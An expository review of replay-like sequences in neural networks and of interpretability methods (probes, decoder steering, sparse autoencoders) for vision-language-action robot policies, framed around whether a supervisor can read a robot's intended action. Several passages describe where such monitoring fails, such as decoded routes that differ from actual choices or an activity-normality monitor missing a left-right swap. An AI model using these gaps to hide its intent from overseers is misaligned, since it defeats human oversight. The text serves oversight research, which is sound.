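The Sokoban agent, which improved its plan when researchers made it stand still, can be compared to a rat that pauses and replays a route. But "replay" has several meanings in machine learning. It can mean training a network on stored experience, simulating a route with an agent's model of its surroundings, or the sequences that a recurrent network produces by itself when its input stops. Writers often conflate these meanings. *A Reinforcement Learning-Based Model for Mapping and Goal-Directed Navigation* (2026) likens hippocampal activity to tree search, to "dreaming", and to eligibility traces, which are fading records of the steps that deserve credit for a reward.

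### Experience stored in a buffer

The oldest meaning of replay in artificial networks is experience replay, which *Brain-Like Replay Naturally Emerges in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) traces to work by Lin in 1992. The training software saves the agent's past steps in a buffer and trains the network on them repeatedly, usually in random order. The buffer is stored outside the network, so an engineer can read it directly without decoding anything. It shows which steps the agent learned from but doesn't reveal what the agent is about to do.

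Hippocampal replay runs in sequence, and *Modeling the function of episodic memory in spatial learning* suggests a reason. In its simulations, replaying experiences backwards spread information about a reward more efficiently than replaying them in random order, provided the agent could replay only a few experiences. If four steps lead to a reward, replaying them from last to first carries the reward's value back to the first step in four updates. Drawing steps at random takes 16 updates on average, though a computer can usually perform the extra ones.

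### An agent that can spend time imagining a route

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, built an agent that can stop and imagine a route before moving. The agent moved through 4 by 4 mazes in which leaving on one side meant reappearing on the other. It had 20 simulated seconds to find a hidden goal and return to it as many times as possible, with the simulator moving it to a random square after each visit. Its weights stayed fixed after training, so it stored what it learned about each new maze in a recurrent memory of 100 units.

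At each turn, the agent can move one square, which takes 400 milliseconds, or run a "rollout", which takes 120 milliseconds. In a rollout, the network picks a move as it normally would, and a small learned model predicts which square that move leads to. The network then picks its next move as if it were on that square. This continues for up to eight moves, or until the agent imagines reaching the goal. The agent then resumes from its real position, with its memory restored to its state before the rollout and two extra inputs: the list of imagined moves and whether they reached the goal. A rollout gives the agent more time to process the information it already has about the maze, but no new information. It is worthwhile if it saves more than 0.3 of a move on average.

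After training, the agent chose a rollout about 30% of the time, and rollouts took up roughly a tenth of its simulated seconds. It chose them more often when it was far from the goal and at the start of a trip. The 94 people who played the same game online also paused longer in those situations. The correlation between a person's estimated thinking time and the agent's probability of running a rollout was 0.186. Thinking time correlated more strongly with distance to the goal, at 0.272, and when the researchers controlled for distance, the agent's correlation fell to 0.070. Low correlations are expected because individual pauses are noisy, but the agent explains only a little more about thinking time than distance does.

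The evidence that the agent uses its rollouts is stronger. The researchers made it run a set number of them before setting off, and it needed fewer moves to reach the goal with each additional rollout, up to at least 15. When they blocked the two extra inputs, most of the benefit disappeared. They also compared rollouts from the same maze, position and memory state. The agent became more likely to take a rollout's first move if that rollout reached the imagined goal, and less likely if it failed. A supervisor who saw only the imagined route could therefore misread the agent's plan, because an agent that has just imagined going left may now be less likely to go left.

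Jensen and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in recordings that Widloski and Foster had made from three rats. The rats kept returning to a home well in an arena whose walls changed between sessions. Their replays crossed walls less often than expected by chance and passed through the home well more often. When a replay reached the home well without crossing a wall, its first step matched the rat's next move 62.2% of the time, compared with 40.3% for other replays. This difference was absent before trips to a well whose location the rat did not know.

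This doesn't show that the replay changed the rat's choice. A rat that already means to go home may both replay the way home and take it. To address this, the researchers examined pauses with at least three replays and found that later replays were more likely to reach the goal, as they would be if each one improved the rat's plan. But the same pattern would appear if the rats tended to stop replaying once a replay reached the goal, which they might have done. The model could explain why a rat replays a route to a shock and then avoids that route. The model fits less well with Gillespie's rats, whose replays of an old goal did not predict whether they would go there.

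The researchers designed the rollouts to resemble forward replay. They made each rollout follow a route through the maze, allowed rollouts only while the agent stood still, and built the channel that returns the result. The agent itself learned when to run a rollout and how to use the result. Networks of every size ran fewer rollouts as training went on, and smaller networks often ran more than larger ones. A large, thoroughly trained robot with the same ability might therefore give a supervisor few imagined routes to read.

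### Sequences that arise from noise

A recurrent network can also produce sequences without anyone adding a rollout mechanism. Krishna, Bredenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Sufficient conditions for offline reactivation in recurrent neural networks*, trained noisy networks to track position from velocity, much like the networks in the grid cell dispute. Noise constantly pushes such a network's activity off course, so it has to learn to correct itself. The best correction it can make from its current activity alone is towards patterns that are common during navigation. When the researchers set the velocity to zero and left the noise on, this correction continued:

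$$\Delta r = \sigma^2\,\nabla_r \log p(r)\,\Delta t + \sqrt{2}\,\sigma\,\eta.$$

Here $r$ is the network's activity, $p(r)$ is how common that activity is during navigation, $\eta$ is random noise and $\sigma$ is the noise's strength. The first term moves the activity towards more common patterns. The second keeps the activity changing at random, and the $\sqrt{2}$ gives the noise twice its usual variance. In the long run, each pattern occurs as often as it did during navigation. If an agent spent three quarters of its time in one room, its resting activity would represent that room about three quarters of the time.

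The simulations supported this. Networks trained on movement around a ring produced positions around the ring at rest, while random networks did not. Networks trained and tested without noise also returned to familiar places, but each of their paths covered less ground. The theory predicts which places will appear, but not their order. In a similar network that tracked heading, a training bias toward anticlockwise turns carried over only partly to the resting activity, which sometimes reversed direction. A supervisor reading such activity would learn where an agent has usually been, but little about where it will go next.

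It also lacks the speed of animal replay. In *Sequential predictive learning*, a study of networks that learn to predict what they will sense, researchers could steer the resting trajectories with an artificial heading signal, according to a summary from Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. Casco-Rodriguez, Krishna and Baraniuk (2026), in *Second-Order Dynamics in Noisy RNNs Produce Exploration and Temporal Compression in Replay*, tried to make the trajectories both faster and more varied. They added two mechanisms after training. One, adaptation, subtracts a running average of recent activity, which pushes the network away from places it has just represented. The other, momentum, carries over part of the previous step:

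$$\Delta r_t = (1-\lambda)\,\Delta r_{t-1} + \big(f(r_t) - r_t\big),$$

where $f(r_t)$ is the activity the network would normally have next. With $\lambda = 1$ nothing changes. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and a steady push in one direction, the steps grow to twice their normal size.

In a simulated T-shaped maze, the unmodified network's activity ran to the end of a route and stayed there. Adding adaptation let the activity continue to other endpoints but slowed it down, and adding momentum restored the speed. With momentum, the activity reached its endpoints in up to 30% less time than the original journeys took, which is up to about 1.4 times as fast. Published estimates for animal replay range from 1–2 times to 8–20 times the original speed, depending on the method. The network learned the routes in training, but the speed-up came from the momentum the researchers added. They had also hidden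 the velocity input at intervals during training to encourage coherent replay.

### Sequences that change what an agent does

Wang and colleagues came closest to looking for replay inside a reinforcement learning agent. Their agent had one module that tracked its location and remembered rewards, and another that chose its moves in a 5 by 5 arena. The two could communicate only when the agent stopped at a reward. At those moments, the first module tended to represent neighbouring squares one after another. When the researchers moved a reward, the agent found the new route without any change to its weights, and positions along the new shortcut appeared more often in its replay.

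Replacing the first module's messages with noise reduced the agent's rewards, but shuffling their order had little effect. The messages seem to have worked as separate pieces of information, such as where the reward now was, rather than as a route. A supervisor who decoded the positions in order would see a path, though the agent was not using them as one. The researchers had built in the rest period, the channel and the location output, while training determined what passed through the channel.

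Ehsani and Cheng (2026), in *Online Preplay and Offline Replay Optimize Action Selection*, simulated spiking place cells connected to a ring of cells that set the direction of movement. They built in the map by connecting cells for nearby places more strongly, and replaced the spatial input with noise during rest. After the agent had learned a path to a goal, replay followed that path, but after random foraging it resembled a random walk. Rest helped most after a moderate number of successful trips, because too few left little to strengthen, and after many the agent had already learned the path.

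While the agent was moving, activity also ran ahead of it along the path it had learned. The ring averaged the directions along that stretch, so an agent whose old path went east and then north would start heading north-east. The agent discovered shortcuts this way, but the decoded sequence still showed the old path while the agent was leaving it, so a supervisor who took the sequence to be the plan would have predicted the wrong route.

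A third model, *REMI* (Wang, Morris and colleagues, 2025), plans with grid cells. The researchers trained some of the network's units to match simulated grid cells, and place-like units emerged alongside them. A separate planner received the grid pattern for a goal and produced imaginary speeds and directions until the grid units reached that pattern. The planner had trained only on places up to one second apart, yet it planned routes between places 10 or 20 seconds apart, including shortcuts. As the grid units advanced, the network also reconstructed what the animal would sense along the way.

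This is closer to an imagined rollout than to spontaneous replay, because the planner drives it towards a goal. It would be useful to a supervisor, since the grid units follow a known code and the reconstruction might show a hazard on the route. But the network did not have to carry out its plans with a body, and it has no mechanism for avoiding walls.

### What happens when a robot pauses

Most current robots offer little opportunity for replay. Zhang and An (2026) report in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* that most vision-language-action models act on the current observation or a short window of recent ones. If such a robot stands still in front of an unchanging scene, its network keeps processing almost the same input and has no memory to carry its activity from one place on a route to the next.

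The pauses are also short, and the network is working during them. *When to Switch* (2026) found that a real robot received no new command for between 0.4 and 2.1 seconds per episode. In the slowest case, the robot was mostly waiting for its network to finish calculating the next movements. Some robots hesitate for longer. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) found that a trained policy often stalled at points that needed precision, where the human demonstrations also contained pauses and small movements. But the policy was still responding to its surroundings, so these stalls don't resemble the input-free rest in the models above.

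More robots now have memories, including some recurrent ones, but many of these memories mainly store past camera images. The strongest released policy on one memory benchmark keeps 32 timestamped camera frames, spread evenly over the episode. Zhang and An tested it on tasks such as picking up a cube three times and then pressing a button. Two five-second pauses cut its successes from 47 to 16 out of 50, because it treated the waiting as progress and pressed the button early. When frames from the pauses were kept out of its memory, the number of successes returned to within three of normal. Stopping a robot to inspect its memory may therefore change what it does next.

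The theory of noise-driven replay also gives little reason to expect replay in these robots. Krishna and colleagues assume a noisy recurrent network that tracks its state only by adding up changes, whereas these robots observe their surroundings directly through a camera. Robots that generate predicted images come closer to imagined rollouts.

### How to look for replay in a robot

A better candidate would be a robot with a recurrent memory, like the one Janny and colleagues drove through real buildings. An engineer could fit a position decoder while the robot moves, then stop the robot and keep the network running with a fixed image and no motion. The first sign of replay would be decoded positions that move away from the robot's actual location and trace a route. The route need not copy a recent journey, and it might even run backwards. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory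 reactivation* notes that backward replay can happen in animals while they consume a reward.

A smooth route would not be enough to show replay, because recurrent memory usually changes gradually, so even meaningless drift can look like a path. Stronger evidence would be routes that avoid the building's walls more often than they avoid the same walls rotated or reflected, the control that Jensen and colleagues used for the rats. An untrained network should fail this test. To check whether the robot uses the sequence, the engineer could restore the memory to its state before the pause and see whether the robot chooses a different path. Shuffling the states and replaying them would show whether their order matters.

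Nobody appears to have published such a test on a robot policy. A negative result would not rule out planning. The Sokoban agent stored its route as arrows on many squares at once, so a search for a sequence of imagined positions could have missed it.

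## Reading robot policies that turn images and instructions into movements

Vision-language-action models, or VLAs, turn camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" into robot movements. Most have little or no memory, and *Recursive Belief Vision Language Action Models* (2026) describes recent ones as working out the same goal and instruction again at every step. A decoder can therefore read only what the network computes from its current inputs. That might still include where the arm is, which object the robot is about to pick up and how the scene will change.

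### From images and words to a block of movements

A VLA first divides each camera image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. It also makes tokens from the words of the instruction and, in many models, from readings of the robot's joints and gripper. The tokens pass through the layers of a transformer. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token separately. This part of the model, called the backbone, usually comes from a model first trained on images and text from the web.

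VLAs differ in how they turn the result into movement. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, represents each action as seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its rotation and one for opening or closing it. It rounds each number to one of 256 values and predicts the seven values one after another, as a language model predicts words.

Other VLAs have a separate action generator, a smaller transformer that reads the backbone's activity and produces a whole block of actions. The one in π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, produces 50 actions at a time. It starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps. To train such a generator, engineers mix a block of demonstrated movements $x_1$ with random noise $x_0$:

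$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1,$$

where $t$ runs from 0 to 1. The generator sees the mixture and learns to predict $x_1 - x_0$, the change that leads from the noise to the demonstration. For example, if one of the numbers is 0.8 in the noise and 2.0 in the demonstration, the right answer is 1.2, and ten steps of 0.12 get there. This method is called flow matching.

If people in the demonstrations sometimes picked up a mug by the handle and sometimes by the rim, the noise can determine which grasp the robot uses. π0.5 computes its backbone activity without the noise, so a decoder reading that activity cannot predict which grasp the noise will produce.

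A decoder can take its input from the image or word tokens at any layer of the backbone, or from the action generator at any layer, any position in the block of movements and any refinement step. In π0.5, the generator alone has 18 layers, 50 positions and 10 steps, which gives 9,000 lists of 1,024 numbers for every block. Many researchers simplify this by averaging over the tokens. A supervisor who only wants to know the next block of movements doesn't need a decoder, because the model outputs the block before the robot carries it out.

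Most of the research uses LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks in four suites of ten. The Goal suite's tasks share one scene, the Object suite has the robot pick up and place different objects, the Spatial suite varies where things are, and LIBERO-10 has longer tasks.

### The search for a transition model

Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, looked for a transition model, meaning a representation of how the scene will change as the robot acts. Decoding the present scene would have shown little, because the camera already shows it. They instead tried to decode the change

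$$\Delta e = e_{t+K} - e_t,$$

where $e_t$ is the average of the image tokens at step $t$, before they enter the transformer, and $K$ is 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. They recorded OpenVLA's activity at four layers on LIBERO episodes, and trained both linear probes and small neural networks to predict the change.

Each probe's score is its $R^2$, the share of the variation that its predictions account for. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The best probes scored between 0.09 and 0.18 one step ahead, depending on the suite, and between 0.52 and 0.67 30 steps ahead. The neural networks never did significantly better than the linear probes.

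The scores at 30 steps are less impressive than they look. Imagine that the scene 30 steps later had nothing to do with the present one but varied just as much, with variance $\sigma^2$. The change would then have variance $2\sigma^2$, and somebody who knew only the present scene could account for half of it:

$$R^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\sigma^2} = 0.5.$$

This is because an unusual scene will probably be followed by a more ordinary one. Probes that receive only the raw image tokens benefit from this too, so they are the right baseline. Molinari and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe, and those with access to OpenVLA's activity did better in every suite and at every distance. But in 12 of the 16 cases, the best of these probes received the raw tokens as well as the activity, so it had more input than the baseline.

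An early version of OpenVLA showed little sign of a transition model, which suggests that training produced some of what the probes detected. But versions with extra training on LIBERO, including the tasks in the test, gave weaker evidence of a transition model than the standard version. If the robot relied on a transition model to do those tasks, one would expect stronger evidence after the extra training.

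The paper's abstract describes OpenVLA as trained by reinforcement learning, and the conclusion treats the result as evidence that this kind of training can produce a world model. But OpenVLA learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, without receiving any reward. The paper's background section states this and counts imitation as a special case of reinforcement learning. The distinction matters because an imitator learns what demonstrators usually do next. A network that has learned that people lower the gripper once it is above a bowl could supply enough information to predict the next image without representing what would happen if the gripper did something else.

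Molinari and colleagues suggest that a supervisor could one day read the predicted change, break it into understandable features, and veto the action if the change looks wrong. They did not build this system. They also did not alter the activity to see whether the robot would act differently. Averaging over the tokens made that test difficult.

### Reading the arm and steering it

In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) trained linear decoders on the backbones of four VLAs. The decoders recovered the gripper's position well, with $R^2$ between 0.81 and 1.00, and its orientation with $R^2$ between 0.53 and 0.99. They were much less accurate on upcoming movements than on the corresponding positions, and movements were about a third harder to decode on recordings from real robots than in simulation. An earlier abstract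 by Buurmeijer and colleagues reported that a linear decoder read movements poorly from OpenVLA, but the full study found some linearly decodable information about movements in all four models.

Some of these scores are unsurprising, because several of the models receive the gripper's position as an input. OpenVLA does not, so it must get the position from the camera image. As with the networks that Luo and colleagues studied, a decoder given only the image might also recover the position, but Buurmeijer and colleagues did not report that comparison.

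Their steering experiments are more informative. They train a decoder with weights $w$ for some quantity, such as how the robot is going to grasp an object. If the current reading $\hat\xi$ is outside the range they want, they add

$$u = (c - \hat\xi)\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

to every token at one layer, where $c$ is the nearest edge of the range. This is the smallest change that moves the decoder's reading to $c$. It guarantees nothing about the robot, so they ran π0.5 with the change in place and watched what it did.

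They compared the method with rewording the instruction and with an earlier technique from *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025). Each unit in a transformer's feed-forward network adds a fixed vector to a token when active. Häon and colleagues compared these "value vectors" with the model's vectors for words. A unit whose vector is close to the one for "slow" is a candidate for controlling speed. By changing the activity of such units, they altered the speed and direction of movement in OpenVLA and π0, the predecessor of π0.5, in simulation and on a physical arm.

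| Preferred behaviour | Unmodified | Reworded instruction | Value vectors | Decoder steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp wine bottle by its base (simulation) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp full coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose banana over metal fork for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose glass over plastic bowl for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The last three rows come from 50 runs each on a real robot. They show that a linear direction in the backbone can influence which object the robot takes and how it takes it, which is much closer to an intention than the position of the arm is. Value vectors worked well for the bowls but made the wine bottle grasp worse, so a unit associated with a promising word may not steer the robot as intended.

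For the three hardware tasks, the researchers fitted their decoders to 50 runs of the unmodified policy on the task they then steered. We don't know whether a decoder that separates bananas from forks on one table would work in another kitchen. Some constraints also need no access to the network. Directly limiting the commanded movements worked well when Buurmeijer and colleagues wanted the arm to lift objects no higher than 10 centimetres, or at least 20. An operator can predict the effect of such a limit, more reliably than the effect of a change to the backbone.

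### Features that match training recordings

The decoders above read quantities that researchers chose in advance. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into separate features, might reveal quantities nobody thought to look for. But Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, found that the large majority of the features they extracted matched memorised sequences from particular training demonstrations. A feature that seems to represent reaching for a bowl may therefore represent something like the middle of one particular demonstration, and stay inactive when the robot reaches for a bowl in a different kitchen.

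Some features were more general and corresponded to a kind of movement or a property of the task. Strengthening them changed the robot's behaviour accordingly in other tasks and scenes. Extra training on small robot datasets produced more memorised features, while larger, more varied datasets produced more general ones. A supervisor would probably have most trouble finding reusable features in a robot that a customer has adapted to one workshop with a few hundred demonstrations.

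A sparse autoencoder can also look accurate while losing information the robot needs. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, tested this on five VLAs by replacing the network's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction while the robot worked. π0.5 succeeded in 81% of runs when they reconstructed each position in the block separately, but in 3% when they averaged over the positions first. Averaging gives the start and end of a block the same activity, so the generator no longer gets different inputs for the approach and the grasp. But X-VLA did better with averaging, at 80% compared with 51%, so the better method depends on the model.

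In OpenVLA, autoencoders that captured 87 to 96% of the variation reduced success to zero at every layer except the last. Grant and colleagues attribute this to the model rounding each output number to one of 256 values. A small error can shift a number to a neighboring value, which the model then uses to predict the numbers that follow. OpenVLA-OFT, a version that outputs unrounded numbers, could work through an autoencoder.

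A feature that tracks something may still not be needed for the robot to succeed. When Grant and colleagues removed one feature at a time, the removal had no effect on success in 28% to 92% of cases, depending on the model. A robot's output contains no words to compare features with, so *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) proposes tying them to events in the robot's behaviour to make them easier to interpret.

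### Instructions that the robot encodes but does not follow

Decoding which instruction a robot has taken in may not reveal what it is about to do. In a workshop abstract, Grant and colleagues reported that a decoder could distinguish different kinds of instruction inside a VLA with 99.3% accuracy, although changing the instruction did not change the robot's behaviour. π0.5 succeeded about as often with no instruction as with the right one. The researchers concluded that the network encodes the instruction but does not use it.

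They have since revised this. With 500 runs per condition, removing the instruction cut π0.5's success from 92.6% to 5.8% on the Goal suite and from 91.0% to 31.6% on the Object suite. The 99.3% figure stands, but the instruction clearly affects behaviour. It matters most in the Goal suite, where the ten tasks share a scene and the image alone doesn't show which one to do.

Robots often fail to follow instructions. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it in 96.7% of 30 runs. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Encoded but Not in Control*. They kept the scene the same and changed the instruction to name a different object that the robot could see and reach. In simulation, four policies still went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3% of trials, and for the requested one in at most 13%. On real robots, π0.5 went for the original object in 80.8% of trials and GR00T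 N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA, did so in 94.2%. Two of the four simulated policies are also trained to predict future images, so this training does not solve the problem.

Yet when Jiang and colleagues trained linear probes on the activity of the instruction's words in π0.5 and GR00T, the probes identified the requested object almost perfectly. The instruction names the object, so anyone who read it would do as well as the probes, and the result shows only that the name survives in the network's activity. A supervisor who used the probe to forecast the robot's target would have been wrong most of the time, while one who guessed the object that the training data paired with that scene would usually have been right.

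In many robot datasets, each scene comes with one task, so a policy can learn to choose its movements from the scene while making little use of the words. This probably explains much of the failure. After π0.5 was trained on such data, the activity of the word tokens in its middle layers grouped mainly by scene, whereas in the original model it had grouped by object. In one example, when the researchers changed the requested object from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, the attention from the object's name stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot picked up the tomato sauce.

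### The route from words to movement

The word tokens may also be the wrong place to look. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) blocked attention between parts of a model to see which connections it needed. When they blocked the π0.5 action generator's attention to the words, the robot still succeeded in 96.5 to 99% of runs on three of the suites, but only 39% on LIBERO-10. Success fell to between 0 and 4% when they blocked the generator's attention to the images instead.

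The instruction may still have affected success on the three suites. When Shi and colleagues instead stopped the words and images from exchanging information in the backbone, success on the Goal suite fell to 11.5%. The image tokens most likely take in information from the instruction in the backbone and pass it to the action generator. A decoder for the robot's actual target might therefore work better on the image tokens or in the generator than on the word tokens.

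Information seems to take a different route through OpenVLA. Blocking the text during action generation reduced the success rate to zero on every suite, while blocking the images left success rates of up to 44%. The text comes after the image in OpenVLA's input, so the text positions can take in visual information before the model predicts an action. A decoder would need to read from a different position in each of the two models.

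However, blocking attention is a crude test. On LIBERO-10, stopping the exchange in π0.5's backbone reduced success to zero, but hiding the words from the generator as well brought it back to 71.5%. Some of the drop evidently occurred because the word tokens were in a state absent from the generator's training, rather than because information was missing.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, changed the instructions in recorded LIBERO-10 tasks and measured the effect on the movements predicted by π0.5 and GR00T. Synonyms had little effect, as they should, but naming an object that wasn't in the scene also had little effect. Swapping "left" and "right" had a strong effect, as did deleting the instruction. The models therefore respond to some of the content, but the test can't show whether they would go to the correct side, because it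 compared each prediction only with the original demonstration.

Another experiment by Grant and colleagues gives the best evidence that a decoder could find a goal the robot uses. They replaced the instruction with filler words and added a single direction to the activity at those words, early in π0.5's backbone. The direction was the average difference between the activity for the real instruction and the activity for the filler. With it added, the robot completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 runs, compared with 139 with the real instruction and 12 with the filler alone. It completed the task in 6 runs when they added a random direction instead, and in 2 when they added the direction for another task.

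This was in the Goal suite, where the model had to use the instruction during training. Similar changes worked in three of the other four models. The researchers did not test whether the added direction could override a real instruction that named a different task. Overriding an instruction would be closer to what a supervisor needs when a robot is about to do the wrong thing.

### Moving activity from one task to another

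In the workshop abstract, Grant and colleagues also recorded the network's activity while the robot did one task, then put it into the network while the robot faced another. The robot did not complete the new task in any of the more than 528 pairs tested. If the activity had contained an abstract skill such as "pick up", it might have helped with the new objects.

The later version reports 1,968 runs with π0.5. The robot completed the new task in 2.6% of them, but its movements resembled those of the old task more than those of the new one in 99.6%. The researchers repeated this on a real arm. When they inserted activity from a block-stacking task, the robot went for the blocks in all 26 trials, although it had been instructed to put a soft toy in a bowl. When they inserted activity from the toy task and the instruction was to stack blocks, it carried out the toy task in 18 of 26 trials.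 Random activity of the same size almost never had this effect.

Grant and colleagues then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position during the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and closed its gripper on nothing. They interpret this as evidence that VLAs store movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace, not to objects.

The experiment does not show this, because the researchers overwrote the last two layers of the action generator, just before the output. The activity there already contains the recorded movements in nearly finished form. In simulation, when they also reused the original noise, the network produced exactly the original action. They reused the noise on the real arm too. So the arm was more or less replaying recorded movements, which would take it to the old position whatever the policy had learned. Without the inserted activity,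 the same policy reached for the object in its new place.

Better evidence that VLAs depend too much on position comes from a test cited by Grant and colleagues, in which moving the objects cut π0.5's success rate from 92–98% to 8–38%. But the test measured only behaviour. To find out whether the network represents positions or objects, one could change the activity earlier in the generator, while it can still combine the change with the current image, and see whether the arm goes to the object's old position or its new one.

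### Where tools for language models mislead

Researchers took most of these methods from work on language models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* lists properties that the methods rely on and argues that a VLA lacks two to six of them, depending on its design. The methods still produce plausible numbers without these properties, but they no longer mean what they would for a language model.

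One such property is a single stream of activity running from input to output. π0.5 has two, one in the backbone and one in the action generator, so information that a decoder can't find in the first may be in the second. Another is a fixed vocabulary at the output, which lets researchers apply a language model's output layer to the middle of the network and see which word scores highest at that point. Jiang and colleagues adapted this method to read movements from intermediate layers. Changing the requested object changed the decoded movements, but the measure didn't show whether they shifted towards the new object, and the robot still mostly went for the old one.

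A language model also computes each word in one pass, whereas a flow-matching generator starts from random noise and makes several passes. Two runs can therefore differ even when the network represents the same thing. When Grant and colleagues inserted identical activity into π0.5 but drew new noise, the actions were off by two to four times the size of a typical action. A researcher who didn't control the noise could easily mistake its effect for that of the intervention.

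Finally, many different movements will pick up a cup, so researchers can't check a robot's movement against one right answer, as they can with a language model's next word. They have to run the robot to see whether a change mattered, which is slow, and faster substitutes are not always reliable. Wulff and Cangelosi tested a common shortcut that estimates the effect of replacing a model's activity without replacing it. The estimates were close to the measured effects for GR00T but not for π0.5. They also found that swapping directions in the instruction strongly affected GR00T's movements but barely changed the overall arrangement of its activity, so a monitor that only checked whether the activity looked normal might miss a change from left to right.

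### How far ahead a reading reaches

The most reliable forecast is the block of movements the model outputs. It covers one action in OpenVLA, 8 in OpenVLA-OFT, 16 in an earlier GR00T and 50 in π0.5. At 15 actions per second, the rate of the recordings from Grant's real arm, these blocks would last from less than a tenth of a second to a little over three seconds. Most movement decoders predict no further ahead than this. Buurmeijer and colleagues, for example, decoded the average movement over the block. Such readings may have other uses. In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla relate them to whether the robot will fail.

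Molinari and colleagues decoded changes in the scene up to 30 steps ahead, even though OpenVLA outputs only one action at a time. Accuracy did not improve significantly beyond 30 steps, and it fell after about 100. As explained above, much of the accuracy at 30 steps could come from information about the present scene.

The choice of an object or a grasp can extend further ahead, since it covers the whole approach. Buurmeijer and colleagues could steer these choices, but they caution that the eventual grasp may not yet be distinguishable early in a run. If the noise influences the choice, the choice may remain open for several blocks, because the generator draws new noise for each block. The camera images determine the choice only when the arm is clearly closer to one option.

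Decoders can identify which task the robot is doing with 97.7 to 100% accuracy in OpenVLA-OFT and 100% in GR00T. But the instruction and the scene usually reveal the task, so this is not evidence of a plan. A fairer test would be to put two identical cans on a table, ask the robot to pick up "a can", and have the decoder predict which one it will take before the arm has moved towards either. The instruction wouldn't indicate which can, and the decoder would have to predict the choice more accurately than an onlooker who knew the robot's habits and could see the first block of movements.

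## Robots that output a predicted future or a written plan

Some robots output a prediction or plan that a supervisor can read without training a probe. World action models predict how the scene will change as well as how the robot will move. If such a model first produced a picture of the gripper closing on the left-hand one of two identical cans, a supervisor could see which can the robot was about to take. Other robots write their next steps in words before they act.

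The supervisor still has to ask whether the robot acts on it. Write $z$ for the predicted future or written plan, $o$ for what the robot senses, $l$ for the instruction and $a$ for the movements. A robot that produces $z$ before it moves follows

$$p(z, a \mid o, l) = p(z \mid o, l)\,p(a \mid z, o, l).$$

The last factor contains $o$ and $l$ as well as $z$, so a network can learn to choose its movements from the camera images and the instruction while hardly using $z$, which would then be a by-product.

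### From a predicted video to a movement

The tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) distinguishes four designs. The first generates future images and derives movements from them. The second derives movements from the video network's internal features instead. The third produces images and movements together, and the fourth predicts the future only during training. Hou and colleagues describe a shift from separate video generators towards designs that link prediction and movement more closely.

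*From Imagined Futures to Executable Actions* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called MoLA. A video generator with 1.5 billion parameters takes the current camera image and the instruction, and predicts what the camera will see as the robot does the task. Three smaller networks, specialising in motion, depth and the objects in the scene, then compare the current image with a predicted one and infer what kind of action would lead from one to the other. Each outputs its result as entries from a list of 128 learned codes. A final network turns these codes, along with visual features of the predicted images, into a block of movements. The whole cycle takes about 0.13 seconds, most of it spent generating the video.

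A supervisor could look at the predicted images, but they may not be clear, because MoLA stops after one refinement step and video generators of this kind normally take many. Taking 20 steps would lengthen the cycle to 2.3 seconds without improving the robot's performance. An engineer could generate a sharper video separately, but the robot wouldn't have acted on that video.

The researchers tested whether MoLA needs its prediction using CALVIN, a simulated benchmark that gives the robot five instructions in a row and counts how many it completes before failing. MoLA completed an average of 4.55. The average fell to 4.22 when the three comparison networks received the current image twice, so that the input showed no upcoming change, and to 4.14 when they received a noisy copy of the current image in place of the prediction.

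The predicted future helps, but the robot completed most of its tasks without that input. It could hardly have followed four instructions in a row without any information about them, so the instructions must have reached the final network another way, possibly through the features of the predicted images. If so, the test understates how much the robot depends on its prediction.

### Altering the predicted future

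*From World Action Models to Embodied Brains* (2026) argues that the form of a prediction matters less than whether the predicted consequence constrains the action. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, tested this by altering predictions inside two models in which the part that produces movements has access to the predicted future. Each prediction has an earlier and a later slot. Mixing noise into both slots, at strengths of up to 0.5, changed the movements by less than 1% and had no substantial effect on success. But swapping the slots lowered success by 6 to 11% on familiar tasks, and by 24 to 32% when the researchers had changed conditions such as the camera angle, lighting or layout.

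Tang and colleagues conclude that the robots rely mainly on the order of predicted events and largely tolerate errors in their content. This is a problem for a supervisor, who would be looking at the content. But the noise may have left enough of the prediction intact to show which object the robot was heading for. Swapping the slots also gives the network an input unlike any in its training, which alone could hurt performance. A more informative test would be to replace a predicted grasp of one object with a predicted grasp of another and see which object the arm takes.

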